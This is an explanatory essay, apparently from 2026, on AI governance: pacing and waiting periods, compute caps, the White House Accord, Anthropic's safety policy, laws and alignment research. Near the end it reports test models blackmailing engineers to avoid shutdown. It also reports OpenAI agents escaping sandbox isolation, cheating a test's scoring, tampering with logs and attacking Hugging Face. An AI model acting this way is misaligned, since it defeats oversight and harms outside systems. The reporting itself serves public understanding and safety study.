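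Supporters of whole-lab inspection writing in AI Frontiers accept that it would expose trade secrets. They argue that this would change little, because staff move between companies and foreign spies can probably steal what they want anyway. But theft is slower and less certain than official access. The supporters also point out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases for more than two decades to count nuclear warheads. This comparison is only partly helpful, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, while someone who reads an AI company's code and messages learns a great deal about how to build its models.

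Better technology could ease the conflict between checking compliance and protecting companies' secrets by letting a company prove that it is following the rules without revealing anything else. Sceptics doubt that such tools could yet withstand a government that physically controls the chips. It might extract the chips' secret keys or use lasers to alter what they record. For now, governments would have to choose between seeing enough to trust each other and keeping their companies' methods private.

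Under the AI 2040 plan, the companies would have few technical secrets to steal. The METR employee who welcomes the idea concedes that it would wipe out some of the world's most valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. According to the essay, a weaker system based on outside auditors is more likely.

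## Slowing development through company pledges and national law

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without halting development. Its supporters agree with advocates of an international regime that safety work needs more time than the AI race allows. But they would start with pledges that a company can make today and laws that one country can pass, and try to bring in rival powers as they go. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies begin to slow down.

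### Why Amodei wants to slow down now

Amodei gave two reasons in his September essay. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. His other reason was the July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

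The figure of 6 to 12 months is his own guess, and the July incident doesn't show how fast the danger will grow. But his argument for slowing down doesn't depend on a precise date, only on the claim that capability is growing faster than safety.

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, but he argues that it makes sense in 2026 because researchers now have models worth studying. He likens alignment work on the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn from them what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research.

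That figure is useful for judging his later proposals. It is also far shorter than the decades MIRI's governance team thinks the research may take, which explains much of the disagreement over whether pacing is enough.

### Evaluators, then coordination

Amodei's plan has three steps, though he says companies and governments needn't take them strictly in order. The first is for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. This means offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process itself. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei wrote in November that its evaluators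 had begun work.

The evaluators matter to the rest of the plan because a company that promises to slow down has to convince its rivals that it is doing so. An outsider who sees only the finished product can't tell whether the company spent the previous two months testing it or using it to design the next one, but an evaluator with a company laptop has a much better chance of finding out.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison fits a legal requirement better than a pledge, because a bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't remove the supervisor over findings it dislikes. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop admitting them.

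The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. According to ABC News, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because OpenAI can test a model for longer without anyone's permission but would be taking a legal risk if it agreed with Google on when each of them may release one.

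The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, ranging from bans on a few obviously dangerous uses to a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

### What other companies have agreed to

Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), which also notes that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about AI earlier that week, so the companies were already under unusual pressure to respond.

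OpenAI's main specific commitment was to give outside evaluators access, as Anthropic had. In August, it had said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of concerns about cybersecurity. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Altman said at the end of September that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private may spare OpenAI some pressure from shareholders, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. On the day of Altman's announcement, OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products, and *The New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before OpenAI's models first broke into other organisations' systems. Evaluators with real access might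 have learned of such warnings earlier.

That same day, 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's term for AI). According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, the companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have under the Accord:

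1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
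4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems are fixed.

Large companies already manage their finances in much this way. The design makes a safety team harder for a chief executive to ignore, because the team's warnings go to a board committee. But a company could have all four layers and still develop AI as fast as it can. The layers test whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could pass. Amodei counts the Accord as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Yet an auditor who visited occasionally and never saw the company's internal messages would seem to satisfy the third layer as Mascellino describes it.

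The Accord is also voluntary. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools but had not named any members.

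The signatories and their hosts already disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The public seems to want more than self-policing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

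### The law Amodei proposes

In his November essay, Amodei moved from pledges to legislation and outlined five principles for a federal law. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details of most of them. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2040 plan.

- **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
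- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a new model to improve later ones.
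- **Pacing the frontier.** Beyond certain levels of capability, models could go ahead only with matching improvements in safety and security.

The attention to internal use matters because a company can learn a great deal from a model, and use it for AI research, long before any customer sees it. A law that covered only commercial releases would miss the activity that worries Amodei most.

He doesn't want the law to replace other restraints. It would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that complied with it could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points, adding that liability is vital but isn't enough on its own. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid the worst catastrophes.

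The law has uncertain prospects. Terry wrote in the conservative magazine *National Review* that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026).

### How a waiting period works

The speed limit is the newest part of the proposal. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to make their chips run more efficiently and to write code that filters training data, and nobody finds this alarming. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds another, without any person understanding the process or intervening. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should allow this.

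It would be hard to define in law how much automation is too much. A waiting period would avoid this problem by restricting when a company can use a new model. For the first 60 to 90 days after a company has a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it couldn't use that model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

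The wait would also give people time to study each model before it helps design the next. If a model had learned to cheat or deceive, researchers might discover this before it wrote much of its successor's training code.

Companies could exploit two of the terms. A company could avoid the "significantly greater capabilities" threshold by releasing a series of small improvements that each fall below it. It could also describe capability research as safety research, since the waiting period wouldn't forbid safety research. Embedded evaluators might notice either tactic, which is another reason the plan depends on them.

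Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the pledge, which Amodei calls an experiment and "a first small step". Anthropic's voluntary measures also include a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

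### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated the effects with their model of AI progress. In models of this kind, people and AI systems do research that produces more capable AI, which then speeds up further research. A waiting period weakens this feedback because the newest AI can't contribute until the period ends.

They looked at two milestones: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock separately ran the same project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

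| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland reports that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

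His figures are medians from wide distributions, so many simulated futures had much shorter or longer delays. They also assume, generously by his own account, that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. A law that covered only large jumps in capability would achieve less. The calculations by Gould and Bostock aren't independent, since both would be wrong if the AI Futures Project had misjudged how much AI speeds up research.

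The delays are small because research doesn't stop during the wait. It continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a new model makes research r times as fast as the previous one did, and that researchers have to wait w days before they can use it. Once they can, making up the lost work takes

w × (1 − 1/r) days

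so this is how far the wait sets them back, as long as no further model arrives in the meantime. The values of r below are illustrative.

| Speed of research with the new model | Time lost to a 14-day wait | Time lost to a 60-day wait | Time lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
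| 4 times as fast | 10.5 days | 45 days | 67.5 days |

A wait therefore slows a company only slightly while new models are modestly more useful for research, but much more once each new model greatly accelerates it. That suits Amodei's purpose, because he fears rapid acceleration. It also helps explain why the wait delays the automation of white-collar work more than the automation of AI research. White-collar automation comes later, after more models, and each model speeds up research more as AI takes over the work. If new models start to arrive more often than every 60 days, researchers will be working with one that is two or three generations old.

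The pretraining delay probably has so little effect for a similar reason. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and then use those improvements in the postponed run.

The waiting period's delay of 126 days, about a third of a year, is well short of the one or two extra years that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his pacing proposals in their current form wouldn't provide that much time. An agency could lengthen the wait, as Amodei suggests and Lifland recommends. But even a very long wait has a limited effect, because people can keep making progress with the AI they are already allowed to use.

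Lifland nevertheless calls the 14-day trial "non-negligible" and welcomes the chance to practise the technique. A company that has tried a waiting period will know which internal teams it affects and where the loopholes are, which would help whoever writes the law. But the modelled delays assume that the measure slows progress at the front of the field. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI may reach the milestone first, and the world would gain less time than the table shows.

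### Compute caps or safety cases

The AI Futures Project and Amodei also disagree about the main tool for slowing AI development. Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without corresponding improvements in safety and security. In practice, a developer would need an adequate safety case to proceed. Lifland and his colleagues see more promise in capping the compute that companies use for AI research and development.

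Blocking unsafe models is appealing because it leaves other models alone and gives companies a reason to invest in safety, since the company with the best safeguards can move fastest. A cap, by contrast, treats careful and careless companies the same.

The difficulty is that someone has to judge whether a model is safe enough. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process that avoids arbitrary and secretive decisions. Lifland replies that contested judgment calls seem unavoidable because people know so little about how to assess AI risk. Many models may fall into Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can prove either safety or danger. For those models, whichever side had the burden of proof would lose, so the outcome would depend more on who had that burden than on how dangerous the model is.

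A compute cap needs no such judgment, because an official can count chips and check how a company divides the chips' time between research and serving customers. The government can also make the cap as strict as it likes. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the available compute. Cutting research compute to a quarter would then halve the speed, and two years of progress would take four. A waiting period could not easily achieve that, because it leaves researchers free to work at full speed with older models.

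A compute cap would also slow safety research unless officials exempted it, and then they would have to decide which research counts as safety. Companies would look for ways to learn more from each experiment, and might pass off some research as ordinary customer service. A cap also slows harmless progress, so it better suits someone who thinks nearly all frontier progress is currently too fast than someone who wants to stop a few dangerous models.

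The disagreement is partly about timing. In the short run, a cap on compute gains time more dependably, because officials can measure compute but not yet safety. If researchers learn to assess models reliably, blocking the unsafe ones would waste less than a cap would. Lifland thinks the government should have the power to block models, despite its problems, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

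### Critics who want a stronger slowdown

The harshest criticism of the November essay came from people who share Amodei's fears. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, had already compared pacing to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control of AI, six such waits would give humanity only 84 extra days.

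As he notes, even this is generous, because it assumes no progress during each wait. If every model doubled the speed of research, the table above would give 42 days, close to Gould and Bostock's 37.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60 to 90 days unless its competitors have to do the same. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or prevent it. He wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). Scott Alexander has argued against this position, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it.

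Anthropic's reluctance makes more sense given how waiting would shrink its lead. If each model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back 30 days per model and use up a three-month lead after three models. A 14-day wait would use it up after about 13. Once a rival was ahead, further waiting by Anthropic would mostly change who builds dangerous AI first. Häggström's principle is strongest if one company's stopping would lead others to stop or shock governments into acting, which nobody has tested.

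Mowshowitz attacks the assumption behind the plan, Amodei's claim that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. He calls this an "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", in which good management and moderate caution are enough, and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But if the industry's best safety practice is "still woefully inadequate", as he believes, other companies copying it won't help much while everyone speeds up.

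Lifland objects more specifically to Amodei's apparent view that a slowdown within one country could make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international deal. He thinks the United States should resume development only if China seems determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

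Lifland admits that Amodei never explicitly says domestic measures would suffice, and Amodei's plan still includes coordination with China. They mainly disagree about how soon researchers could learn to align superintelligence with high confidence. National law might provide most of the time needed if this takes one or two years, but if it takes ten, slowing development in one country can only be preparation for a broader slowdown.

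### Who writes the rules and who checks them

Other critics worry that pacing would give the leading companies too much power. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few firms would write rules for everyone. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya was harsher, accusing Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic, according to Berkowitz. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) anticipated this suspicion when Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, predicting that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

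These measures could favor large companies. A large company can afford a compliance department more easily than a small one can, and companies that meet regularly to set standards, as the Accord's signatories promised to do, will probably choose standards they already meet. A government power to block releases would also be a heavy burden on developers of open models, because they can't recall a model once anyone can download it.

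The measures that would slow development the most apply to the leading companies. Anthropic's waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company six months behind could keep using its latest model without waiting. A law that worked the same way would help smaller rivals catch up. The danger that leading companies will entrench their position comes more from letting companies set the standards than from slowing development, and it is a good reason to let elected governments write the rules. OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

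Elham Tabassi, who led work on AI risk management at the US standards agency NIST, has criticised auditing that companies control. An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its findings. The company may also decide which questions the evaluator can pursue and what the public can read. METR's experience with redactions and restricted discussion shows that such limits can arise even when both sides act in good faith.

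Employee-like access partly addresses Tabassi's objection, because evaluators who can look around depend less on what managers choose to show them. But the company still decides whether they stay, so they aren't independent. Amodei's proposed law would go further by making access compulsory and having government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. Its success would depend on details his outline doesn't specify, such as who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether they may publish a finding the company disputes.

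## What step-by-step measures have achieved so far

Companies have published safety frameworks since 2023, and the first laws on frontier AI have applied for about a year. Nobody has measured how much these steps have reduced the risk of catastrophe, because nobody can observe the same years without them. The absence of a catastrophe so far does little to distinguish a dangerous situation from a much safer one. The chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe would be 86% if the risk were 5% a year, and 97% if it were 1% a year.

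The remaining evidence is indirect, and much of it shows only that people have written policies, reports and laws. These lower the risk only if they change what companies build or how well their safeguards work. There is some evidence of such changes for biological misuse and for kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, but much less for AI that far exceeds human ability.

### How Anthropic's framework changed

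Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first safety framework from a frontier company. The original version, from September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defined the early levels in detail and left the later ones mostly blank. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sums up the promise as "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. This was a high safety standard, but it bound only one company.

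The best evidence that the policy lowered a risk is ASL-3, which Anthropic put into effect in May 2025. To meet it, Anthropic built better classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. This puts another barrier in the way of someone who wants to make such a weapon. In a review of its own record, Anthropic (2026) says the RSP led it to build these classifiers and notes that some other companies have built similar ones.

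How much this helps depends on how dangerous the models would otherwise be, and Anthropic is in Karnofsky's grey zone on that question. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish.

Other commitments had mixed fates:

| Commitment | What Anthropic did | Its reason |
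|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Missed the deadline once by three days, then changed the interval to six months (October 2024) | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| Require stricter safeguards once a model can copy itself and survive on its own | Made this a checkpoint that prompts further tests (October 2024) | The abilities it first had in mind didn't justify ASL-3 |
| Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dropped it (March 2025) | New abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
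| Protect ASL-3 models from theft by most sophisticated insiders | Excluded all sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | Few employees could steal a model, and theft wasn't the main danger at this level |
| Hold back any model without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | Dropped it (February 2026) | One company can't make the whole industry safe |
| Find more serious ways around its biological and chemical safeguards than its bug-bounty participants do | Met it in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target | |

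In its review of the first year, Anthropic also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Another set of tests wasn't designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic couldn't predict such margins with confidence, so it removed the requirement.

Many of these changes are defensible, and Anthropic also added some requirements, including new thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. But most of its changes to existing promises loosened them. Anthropic narrowed the rule on insiders the same month it activated ASL-3.

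The most important change to Anthropic's policy came in February 2026. Anthropic had expected that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the evidence was too ambiguous, and American politics moved towards competitiveness and growth. The higher safety levels also looked impossible for one company to reach alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

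Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, or if every competitor that has or will soon have one can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's safeguards aren't yet as good. Neither condition applies in a close race with careless rivals. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

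GovAI prefers this honesty to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but worries that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken theirs.

### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

Nine months later the new policy had its first serious test. Anthropic considers one of its thresholds, for recursive self-improvement, met if AI progresses as much in one year as it would have in two before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubled progress would mean growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

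On 10 November 2026, shortly before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this more on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress than on what current models had done. Waiting for firmer evidence is also risky, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that produced it is already over. Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

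In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the factor was 1.97. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's researchers call it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner notes that most of those involved leaned against this. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

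Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic was supposed to hold back a model that crossed a dangerous threshold until adequate safeguards were in place. Under the current policy, crossing this threshold makes outside review compulsory if a risk report has significant redactions. Anthropic also plans to keep full logs of important development work, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and test its models' alignment more systematically. These measures could be valuable, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop until they work. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

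METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. This is about the closest thing to an independent measurement of risk in the public record, but outsiders can check little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

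Outside review has still improved quickly. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. For the November assessment, METR saw extensive private data and had the right to say whether redactions had removed anything important.

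### Other companies

Within months of Anthropic's first RSP, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's index, in which outside experts grade companies' safety practices, gives a rough idea of how the rest of the industry compares. The table shows the grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, beside the overall scores from its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). A score of 4.0 corresponds to an A.

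| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
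| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Nearly all of the decline came from companies at the bottom of the table, and the top three scores hardly changed. A drop of 0.03 points lowered OpenAI's overall grade from C+ to C. The July edition also used more indicators of current harms, so small differences between editions mean little.

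Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, and the index lists among its reviewers the founder of an organisation concerned with existential risk from AI. A more sympathetic panel might have given higher grades, but the gap between companies, and the fact that none scored above D+ for existential safety, would be harder to attribute to the reviewers' views.

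Even a perfectly fair index would grade practices, and good practices can fail or fall behind what companies are doing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies and more countries have safety institutes, but that these measures aren't keeping pace with AI deployment.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act.

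| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | AI Act duties from August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Whom it mainly affects | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Similar large developers | For the safety chapter, developers of the most capable models, usually above 10^25 FLOP |
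| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | Write a safety framework; assess and reduce severe risks before release; report incidents |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
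| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own framework risks a fine, whereas before it risked only embarrassment. But the law mostly enforces what companies choose to promise, which gives them a reason to promise less. The fines are also modest, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that SB 53's main duties cover.

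The EU code comes closer to a high safety standard. A company that signs it agrees to go ahead with a model only after deciding that the most severe risks are acceptable. But the company sets its own criteria for "acceptable" and explains them to the EU's AI Office. Meta refused to sign, but still has to obey the AI Act.

Governments have had little time to enforce any of this. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the European Commission gained its power to fine these developers only in August 2026. The largest legal action so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November over the July cyberattack by the company's agents. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If California wins, companies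 will have reason to worry about how well their safeguards work, not only whether they have published them.

### What alignment research has fixed

Karnofsky's playbook put alignment research first among the steps worth taking, and this research provides some of the clearest evidence of progress. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do part of it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules). The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on small open models, and kept what raised the safety scores without making the models much less capable.

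The automated researchers found improvements for all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on safety benchmarks they hadn't seen, in a separate audit that used long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would reach 94 with the automated researchers' methods and 68 with the human researchers' methods.

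The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because the 85% appears to be the average for their best ideas after repeated testing, and the 20% the average for ideas that experienced people proposed. Still, the result supports Karnofsky's hope that aligning AI might come to require few resources.

The experiment's main limit is that it covered only failures with existing benchmarks. Chen and colleagues note that they chose these because it is hard to measure whether automated research makes AI more aligned overall. Such benchmarks wouldn't catch the hidden aims that worry Kokotajlo. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases" and convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

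In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied how far good behaviour carries over to new situations. They started with fictional dilemmas in which AI models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test.

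Anthropic found that explaining the reasons for good behaviour to a model works better than showing it examples. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that in one experiment, training on answers that included ethical reasoning cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, while training on the same answers without the reasoning cut it only to 15%. In another experiment, training a model on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training it on 28 times as much data resembling the test scenarios.

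Kutasov and colleagues also report that training directly on cases like those in the test raised the score without improving behaviour in separate audits. A company that looked only at the test would have thought it had solved the problem. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

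Even a genuine perfect score on a test doesn't rule out failures. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 3,000 failures in a million similar tasks. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may realise they are being tested more often than the company believes.

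### The incidents of summer 2026

Everyday AI use rarely shows whether a safeguard works against a determined and capable agent, but the July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents did. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from one another and the outside world. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to METR's report, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least one agent called the plan malicious and refused to take part, but the others carried on.

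The isolation failed, and nothing else stopped the agents for days. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, about a week after the main events, and then let two METR researchers and Greenblatt work at its offices for six days. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that, apart from the exceptions they noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some readers of the report still thought OpenAI's terms were too restrictive and wanted investigators to be as independent as those who examine plane crashes.

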